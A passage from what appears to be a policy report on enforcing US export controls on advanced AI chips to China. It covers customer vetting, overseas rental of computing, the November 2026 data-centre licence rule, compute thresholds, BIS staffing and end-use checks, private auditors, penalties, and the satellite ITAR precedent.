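### What sellers ask a buyer

Sellers already make know-your-customer checks, but these are usually basic. An exporter typically collects the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compares them with a local business register. A shell company can supply all of these truthfully. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also find out who ultimately owns the buyer and in what proportions, who runs it, what it will use the chips for, and the address where it will use them.

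The exporter then checks those names against the government's lists of restricted parties, such as BIS's trade blacklist, called the Entity List. Commercial software can automate this and search corporate filings for hidden links. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method medium, because incomplete or old data can hide a complex ownership structure. Checking the lists also won't catch a company that officials suspect but haven't listed, such as Megaspeed. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports criticism of the Commerce Secretary because his department had not added Megaspeed to the Entity List.

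Listed companies can also buy through firms they own. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a September 2025 rule that extends the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a Singapore firm that leases servers, an exporter must treat that firm as if it were listed. If the second company cut its stake to 15%, the automatic restriction would end, but the combined 45% stake would still be a red flag.

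To apply the ownership test in BIS's Affiliates Rule, an exporter must trace every buyer to its ultimate owners (Tewarie, 2025, *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*). If it can't establish the ownership, it must apply for a licence. Companies had little time to practise this before the government suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

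For advanced chips, the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters matters even if the company is not on a restricted list. Some Chinese firms may not have needed a front. Quartz (2026) describes questions over whether they obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their own subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the required licences. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, there was confusion about whether such sales needed a licence. Better vetting would not have stopped a seller who knew who the buyer was and thought the sale was legal. BIS's guidance of May 2026 removed the ambiguity, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

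### Audits and line-of-business checks

An auditor can check whether sellers are doing this work. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an exporter would file a report on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS would automatically match the reports against licences and shipping records to find customers with no report, and officials would read the high-risk reports. BIS would first have to create a system for accrediting auditors.

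Matching the records would expose an exporter that skipped its checks, but it would help less when a well-prepared front company deceived a careful exporter, because the paperwork would be in order. Five companies with the same secret owner could also avoid reporting by each buying slightly fewer chips than the number that requires a report.

Another check compares a customer's stated use for the chips with its known business, which an auditor researches in registry filings and annual reports. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a low rating because a sophisticated smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order.

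A cloud company is the best cover of this kind because it has a good reason to order thousands of chips and its customers decide what the chips compute. CNAS's estimate of smuggling allowed for smugglers who set up real cloud companies and divert only part of their stock. Closer vetting makes such a scheme harder, because the smuggler needs plausible owners, premises and accounts. It also produces written statements, and prosecutors can later use any that prove false.

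### Renting abroad

A company barred from buying AI chips can instead rent them in someone else's data centre. The buyer is then genuine, and the chips stay at the declared address and pass every location check.

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips and planned to train a model there and take it back to China. At eight chips per server, the servers would hold 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

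The company had used the same data centre the previous July through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian business, which they thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur. A check of only the customer's name and address would have found a local business, and the data centre operator, who should have checked further, had suggested using one.

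Large Chinese companies rented computing capacity openly. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. They typically leased capacity from data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, and a Singapore operator described the business as legally compliant. China does not let these companies take private data abroad, so a model that needs a Chinese client's private records has to finish its training in China.

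Business Standard reports that the Institute for Progress projected remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power inside China, so renting may matter about as much as smuggling.

### What Chinese developers would lose

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the six months between releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss. The person thought K4 could slip to around mid-2027 (The Business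 Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

This is one anonymous person's account of an internal forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of access, which the new American rule does not impose. American companies are also slowing Chinese developers by trying to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' sources blamed both these efforts and the limits on renting for delays at Z.AI, another Chinese developer. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the distillation measures to affect smaller updates first and the limits on renting to affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

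Moonshot's behaviour is better evidence of how much it values the access. It had agreed to rent a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million and to pay about half in advance, when around 15% is usual. It dropped the deal within days of the new rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

Moonshot has looked for clusters of 8,000 or more processors in Europe, mainly to run models for users, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* in Tom's Hardware. Other developers would lose less if they couldn't rent chips abroad. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek trained its models in China, on chips it had bought before the export bans.

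### The data-centre control of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the export regulations disrupted Moonshot's plans. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the arms-embargoed group or Macau. The control would also apply if Moonshot moved to Europe. If it rented 8,000 B200s there, they would have 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold.

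BIS counts the capacity these companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones, which are separate sites networked to share work as a single pool. If an operator rented 400 H100s in Spain and 400 in Portugal to a Chinese developer and ran them as one system, the total of 800 would exceed the threshold of 758.

The control also applies to later changes of use. Suppose a Spanish operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change as a transfer within Spain, even though the chips haven't moved, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that the licence requirement applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review.

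To show that it lacked knowledge of a barred use, a supplier must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns and controls each customer, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. They may also have to cover the customers' projects. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the export control extends to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

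This works well against simple front companies, because an operator can no longer protect itself by asking no questions. But the supplier then relies on the operator's vetting, which has its own weaknesses. A dishonest operator like the one in the Malaysian case could hand over a file that showed only a customer in Kuala Lumpur, and even an honest operator may not know that a European software firm is working for Alibaba.

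The control has two gaps. National Law Review points out that it covers only foreign data centres, so its text does not restrict Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The control also exempts data centres that provide these companies with computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or filter products and content for shoppers and social-media users. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems with generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

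A customer could train a language model on the same chips, so BIS would have to find out what the customer is computing to enforce the exemption. Most chip controls avoid having to do this.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to covered companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. According to Lin, BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case, so some Chinese companies may lawfully keep their access.

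### Authority over rented chips

BIS used to tell companies that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It gave that opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) also cites a related BIS opinion from 2011 and says companies had relied widely on all three.

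The new rule treats a switch to a barred renter as a transfer of the hardware, which ties the licence to the chip instead of the service. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind BIS's rules, supports every part of this approach. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access that threatens national security or foreign policy. That request will make it harder for BIS to persuade a court that it already had this power. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

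BIS's legal position is strongest for chips that still need an export licence, because it can make limits on cloud use a condition of the licence. Its position is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. Morrison Foerster reports that the stated penalty for operators that continue without one is that they may "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips therefore has good reason to apply, however a court might eventually rule.

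BIS also says that some past rentals were illegal. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that these words always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

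This reading has some support in ordinary English, since an operator that buys a thousand chips to serve a single Chinese customer has bought them for that customer. But the older opinions support the opposite reading, as does BIS's conduct in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS warned then that supplying data centres to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If such training was already illegal whenever the Chinese company was the main user, BIS would have been expected to say so in that warning. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims may also discourage cooperation, since an operator that fears punishment for an old lease has a reason to withhold its customer records from BIS.

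A customer can pass the 50% test but exceed the 12 million TPP threshold, or the reverse. Nvidia has reportedly told data centres to give Chinese customers no more than 49% of their capacity. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that share would be 4,900 chips, more than six times the threshold. In one with 700 H100s, a Chinese customer using 60% would have 420 chips, well below the threshold, but would fail the 50% test.

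### How much training the threshold allows

The threshold is a limit on capacity, the rate at which chips can calculate. The number of operations that go into training a model also depends on how long the chips run and how efficiently. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 758 of them run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they perform:

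758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Lawmakers have used larger numbers to identify powerful models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Diffusion Rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, under the same assumptions.

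| H100s rented | Comparison | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | The November 2026 threshold | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 2,048 | Number of chips DeepSeek used for V3 | 143 days | 3.9 years |
| 8,000 | Smallest cluster Moonshot sought in Europe | 37 days | 1 year |
| 32,500 | 43 times the threshold | 9 days | 90 days |

A company at the threshold would therefore need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But training a strong model can take far fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model when it came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, which 758 H100s could perform in about two years. Better algorithms have since reduced the computation needed for a model of that quality.

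The threshold is thus far below the computing needed to train a frontier model from scratch, but the gap will shrink. If better methods halved the computation that a given model needs, a company just under the threshold could train it in half the time, and BIS would have to halve the threshold to keep the same protection. Other work, such as adapting an existing model, needs far less computing than a flagship training run. Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing either.

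A capacity threshold also treats short and long rentals alike. A Chinese university that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold but get only 3.4 × 10²² operations. A company that rented 750 for a year would stay below it and get about 9.4 × 10²⁴. But capacity is easier to check, because the operator knows how many chips a contract provides before the customer logs in but can only estimate how many operations the customer will perform.

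### Counting computation from bills

Cloud companies could report the number of operations as well, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's work achieves. Suppose a customer's bill shows 500 H100s for 60 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the customer performed about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operator knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁴. Records of power use can narrow that range. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a small project from a frontier training run, and the operator can make it without reading the customer's data or code.

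Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They rate the method medium. It would suit a limit on total computation. Section 744.24 does not impose one, but the same records would show whether a customer had exceeded the capacity threshold. Twice-yearly reports would be too slow to stop a 90-day training run, so BIS would need an earlier warning when a customer signed a large contract.

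A customer can keep each provider's count below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers. If a Chinese developer rented 500 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, it would have 2,000, or 2.6 times the threshold. Each provider could report its 500 honestly and see nothing wrong. As section 744.24 is worded, the combined total would not require any of the four to get a licence, because BIS adds up capacity only within a data centre or across linked ones.

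Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. Rival providers may be reluctant to reveal who their customers are, and they would also have to recognise the same customer under different names. If the developer rented through a different subsidiary each time, BIS could add the four reports together only after every provider had traced its customer to the same ultimate parent. Front companies are designed to prevent such tracing, so they could also prevent BIS from counting the developer's total computation.

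Splitting a large training run across four unconnected sites also makes it much harder for the developer, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Networking the sites to share the work could make them "linked data centres" under the rule. Small experiments and running a finished model for users are easier to divide. Checks on individual data centres are therefore better at stopping a single large training run than at limiting how much computing a Chinese company rents in total.

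## Who would do the checking, and with what means

Monitoring requires people to read cloud companies' usage reports, ask why a buyer's chips have stopped signalling, and visit suspicious-looking buildings. In the United States this is mainly the job of BIS, which also polices exports of many other goods with military uses.

### BIS's staff and money

The administration has asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget. The table's totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and its other figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, the testimony of Kessler (2026), who runs the agency.

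| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the request includes 290 more agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million. That is about $485,000 a post. Congress had not approved the new posts as of late November 2026. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's 2026 budget already sets aside at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on AI chips and related technology, enough for about 20 posts at that price.

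BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the Commerce Department in 18 months. Others said three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. The department acknowledged that it had temporarily assigned agents to guard him because of threats, and said it had increased the number of agents.

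Sources disagree about how many officers do checks abroad. A member of Congress put the number at 11 in February 2026. BIS gave the same figure for fiscal 2022 and 2023 in its reply to the Commerce Department Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia. Those officers and one analyst worked from ten places, and two agents based in the United States travelled to other countries. Kessler's figure of 25 may include posts that BIS has not filled, since Congress recently provided money to hire more.

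### Checks compared with chips

In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine, or that it has the goods and is using them as declared. BIS recorded 2,988 checks across fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year for all goods and countries. That is about 136 a year for each of the 11 officers, although the travelling agents did some of the checks.

Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus, 38 found signs of a violation, and officers could not complete another 94, for example because they couldn't find the company. BIS cites this combined failure rate of almost 20% as evidence that the checks work. The rate doesn't show how common violations are overall, because BIS chose high-risk shipments to check.

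BIS approved 642 checks on delivered goods in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That ratio exaggerates the problem because most American exports are harmless or outside BIS's authority. It is more worrying that BIS left 99 of the checks open for months or years, and that 23 of those never took place. Managers learned of this only from the auditors, because the case-tracking system can't send reminders and supervisors have to open each record by hand.

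BIS's choice of targets also depends on old technology. The eight specialists who chose the checks in the Russia audit searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years. BIS designed its case-tracking system for investigations, and the system can't combine data from several sources. The inspector general had found similar weaknesses in 2020. BIS plans to replace its systems, which it would need to do before it could make much use of a chip register.

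Onni Aarne and Grunewald estimate in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips, with more visits to larger sites, would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. For five million chips abroad, that means 4,200 inspections a year, nearly three times as many as BIS does for all goods. If each officer did 136 a year, BIS would need about 31 officers doing only these inspections, and it has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

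The 95% figure applies to a randomly chosen chip, not a randomly chosen buyer. Inspectors would visit large sites more often, so a company with eight diverted chips would be much more likely to escape notice than one with 8,000.

### What a host government must allow

American officers can't enter a foreign data centre without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and its officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. Under an October 2022 policy, the government has 60 days to make the check possible, a BIS official told the Senate (Kurland 2024). If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of exports to that company.

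BIS listed 31 parties in China for this reason in 2023. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, so the threat may have worked, though China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that period. Checks fell to 174 in fiscal 2024, which is very few for a market where BIS has since approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips. Sixty days is also plenty of time to hide a diversion, since the Super Micro servers allegedly left for China within weeks.

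Malaysia is starting to collect information that BIS could use. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export or tranship powerful American AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would also have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI processors they import. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects and 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

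The disclosure requirement is not yet law. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027, and that the duty to declare processors will cover only those under US export controls. Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, Malaysia could count missing chips but not identify them. Electricity use would not help, because it is a poor guide to how many chips a building holds.

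Malaysian law also has a narrower purpose than the American controls. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari, when asked about Megaspeed's local subsidiary, said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. A Malaysian permit covers the movement of a chip, so renting the chip to a Chinese company may be legal there even if it breaks American rules. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that even for re-exports, Johari wants shipping manifests before he acts. BIS has sales records and Malaysia has import records, so each government has part of the evidence the other needs.

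The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities are also investigating Megaspeed. In a separate case in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. A government can therefore prosecute a smuggler for lying under its own law without enforcing American export controls.

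Taiwan's customs officers have the best chance to stop servers shipped directly from Taiwanese factories to other Asian countries, since American export filings don't cover those shipments. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that exporters need a permit to supply. The listing blocks open sales to the two companies but not sales to an unlisted front company in Malaysia.

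### Private auditors

Aarne and Grunewald would have private firms do most of the inspections. Importers of certain goods would have to hire and pay an auditor accredited by BIS. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise auditors that failed to carry theirs out. BIS could make auditing a condition of a licence, or let buyers who accepted auditing import chips without a licence.

The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or about 0.005% of their purchase price. With 840 inspections a year, that is just under $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for work that often involves foreign travel. But even at $20,000 per inspection, the cost would be about $17 per chip per year.

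BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme, whereas doing the inspections itself would take about 31 officers. Those officers would cost about $15 million a year at the price per post in the 2027 request. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditors would cost $12.5 million for the same five million chips, so auditors may not be much cheaper. The main advantages of using them are that buyers would pay and that the number of inspectors could grow with the market. Buyers would also agree to inspections before receiving the chips, so an auditor might not have to wait 60 days for a visit, although the host government could still refuse to let foreign auditors in.

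Auditors depend on the companies they inspect for their income, which is the obvious objection to using them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

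Evidence from factory inspections also suggests that it matters who employs the auditor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways in which a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers, and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, researchers and the pollution regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

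The Gujarat arrangement would suit chips well. Importers could pay into a fund, and BIS could choose the auditor for each site. With its present staff, BIS could reinspect 5% of the 4,200 sites visited each year, or 210 sites. Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers become auditors, which is harder to defend because Nvidia's inspectors have often been salespeople.

Auditors also need reliable information. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are the buyer's own statements, so a smuggler will not disclose smuggling in them. An auditor would need the seller's list of serial numbers. BIS would also have to require an audit contract before delivery, because otherwise a shell company could sell its chips and disappear before hiring an auditor.

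### Penalties so far

BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. The largest recent settlements were $252 million from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence, over chip-design software. Both are large American companies that could afford to pay. The main AI chip cases are criminal prosecutions of individuals and small companies. Among those prosecuted, Hsu in Texas and Sun in the Super Micro case have pleaded guilty, and Earthmade's owner has been charged.

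The difference matters to the Commerce Secretary's argument that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. New agents who spent their time pursuing shell companies would probably bring in much less.

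BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, who heads BIS's enforcement unit, told Congress that penalties could start at four times the value. He also wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, so it has little time to spare if it discovers a violation late.

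### When diversion stops paying

A simplified calculation shows how penalties and detection work together. Suppose a smuggler earns half the shipment's value if nobody catches it. If officials catch it, it earns nothing and pays a penalty of *k* times the value. With a probability *p* of being caught, the smuggler's average profit, as a share of the shipment's value, is:

0.5 × (1 − *p*) − *k* × *p*

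The smuggler's expected profit falls to zero when *p* = 0.5 ÷ (*k* + 0.5). At any higher probability, the smuggler loses money on average.

| Penalty the smuggler actually pays | Diversion stops paying above |
|---|---|
| Four times the value | 11% |
| Twice the value, the present maximum in large cases | 20% |
| The value of the shipment | 33% |
| 0.4 times the value (a fourfold fine of which officials collect a tenth) | 56% |
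| Nothing | Never |

Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of chip smuggling comes to light. At that rate, smuggling would already lose money if every exposed case led to the current maximum fine and the smugglers paid it. But a case reported in the press may not lead to a fine, and a shell company with no assets can't pay one. Its owners can close it and set up another while BIS is still investigating, so doubling the maximum fine would do little to deter them.

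Seizing the chips is more effective because a smuggler has usually paid for them. Losing a shipment costs about as much as a fine equal to its value, so seizing more than a third of shipments would make smuggling unprofitable even without fines. In Hsu's case, officers stopped most of the chips before they left the country. Prison also deters people, but only those American officials can arrest or extradite. Large fines are more useful for making established sellers vet their customers.

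Rewards for informants could raise the detection rate without many more inspectors. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* describes a bill of the same name that would give people who report violations 10–30% of the fine if penalties exceed $1 million. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Since the money would come from penalties, an employee would gain more by exposing a large server builder than an empty shell company.

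### What BIS could support

BIS can now support only targeted checks. The table shows what closer monitoring would require, assuming five million controlled chips outside the United States.

| Level of monitoring | Work involved | What BIS would need |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to selected high-risk sites | Part of the present 1,500 checks a year | Better case tracking and faster access from host governments |
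| Location signals from every connected chip | Automatic tests and follow-up of silent chips | A chip register, modern data systems, more investigators and up to $12.5 million a year for reference servers |
| Regular random inspections, mostly at large sites | About 4,200 visits a year | About 31 dedicated officers, or private auditors and 6 to 14 staff to supervise them |
| Inspections of every small buyer and checks on every renter | A separate sample for each buyer and tracing of each renter's owners | Many more inspectors, and foreign laws that make operators disclose their customers |

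The 2027 request would provide enough overseas officers for the third level only if most of the 40 new ones worked on AI chips. BIS should replace its data systems first, because new officers would otherwise depend on the current spreadsheets to choose which sites to visit. It could also begin automatic location checks before hiring officers for regular inspections.

Even a well-funded, well-staffed BIS will be slow if its leaders are reluctant to act on what its investigators find. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. RedState reports that the Treasury, the State Department and two other agencies had supported listing it, but Commerce had to carry out the decision.

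## What close monitoring costs in trade, security and trust

Close monitoring requires paying officials, and it may also reduce exporters' sales, make chips less secure, and lead foreign buyers to stop trusting American suppliers. Critics of the Chip Security Act raise all three concerns, but they often blame monitoring for harms that come from banning sales.

In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt asks Congress to keep three measures out of the annual defence bill, arguing that together they could push customers towards foreign suppliers. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip sales to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Only the third, the Chip Security Act, would monitor chips that companies may lawfully export.

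### The price of waiting and the price of checking

The seller loses the whole sale if a licence is refused, and a slow decision delays the buyer. Suppose a company buys a $34,000 H100 with money borrowed at 10% a year, a rate chosen for illustration. Each day it waits for a licence costs about $9 in interest, and a six-month wait costs $1,700. The servers for timed location checks would cost at most $2.50 per chip per year. Private audits would cost about $17 per chip per year even at $20,000 a visit, which is less than the interest on two days of waiting.

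These figures leave out the time companies would spend on reports and false alarms, which nobody has measured well. A Reuters report in The Standard says the Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs but gives no amount. Nvidia's July 2026 warning of "a material impact on our business" was about a proposal to restrict Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

### The satellite precedent

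Tiahrt voted for the 1998 law that critics of chip controls cite most often. In the mid-1990s, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American satellites. Engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate without the licences they needed to discuss the rockets, and members of Congress feared that their help had improved China's missiles. Congress responded with the 1998 law, which moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list, so exporters had to follow the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also govern missiles and fighter jets.

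According to *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (Chao, 2009), which summarises a study by the think tank CSIS, the US export rules for satellites (ITAR) covered every component, down to a simple bolt. A European manufacturer that used one American part needed the US government's permission to re-export the whole satellite. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no American parts.

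American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) takes these figures from a 2007 government study, which also estimated that the ITAR process cost American companies $588 million a year in foreign sales. The bureau's newer survey of 3,780 organisations put the losses at between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years to 2012, or $247 million to $500 million a year. Most of the exporters that reported a loss put it below $2 million, but two put theirs above $100 million. One respondent said that foreign customers were often surprised that they might have to wait an extra six months.

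These are the companies' own estimates, and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to blame it for lost orders. Some estimates also include sales that the law banned outright. The Space Review puts American satellite makers' losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, but that figure combines lost business in China with three to six contracts lost elsewhere.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the fall in market share is poor evidence against the rules. The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The earlier fall followed the collapse of the telecoms boom, which bankrupted American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. The statistics also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so ITAR-free satellites could not have affected the figures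 until the first one launched in April 2005. That left only the last nine months of the period in which the share was 41%.

Hoffner adds that the best-selling ITAR-free model did contain American parts, whose suppliers had neglected to get licences. The model's manufacturer had abandoned the whole line by 2013.

American companies probably did lose some sales because of the rules, as Hoffner accepts, and Chao found that small suppliers suffered most because they had fewer staff to handle licences. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that ITAR caused the 22-point fall. The main attraction of an ITAR-free satellite was that its owner could launch it from China, which American law in effect banned for satellites with American parts. *The First Barrier*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes a Eutelsat satellite built without American parts for a Chinese launch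 that cost up to 40% less than Western competitors' bids.

### What happened when officials monitored launches

The satellite industry bore both kinds of cost, because the 1998 law also created a monitoring scheme. Defense Department staff reviewed technical documents, attended engineers' meetings and watched launches in countries that were neither in NATO nor among a group of other close allies. The manufacturers reimbursed the department for salaries and travel.

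The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that reviewing licences for satellite parts going to partner countries had little security benefit and put American companies at a disadvantage. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 of these licences, for 36 countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and denied or returned only 0.3%, about six. But the two departments wanted launch monitoring to continue. It had covered more than 100 launches over ten years, and they knew of no unauthorised transfer of technology in that time. No monitors had been present at the discussions that led to the law.

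That record is less impressive than it sounds. No American satellite flew on a Chinese rocket after June 1999, so for most of the decade the monitors were not dealing with China, the country that had worried Congress. The record would also omit any leak that nobody noticed.

The departments complained that Congress dictated what they monitored. Staff had to watch low-risk tasks, such as the return of test equipment to the United States, but not discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian rocket engine. If staff chose to monitor those discussions, the department had to pay, because it could charge companies only for monitoring that the law required. A chip-tracking law could avoid this by letting BIS move its inspectors to riskier sites and charge for visits to any site.

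### Where chips differ from satellites

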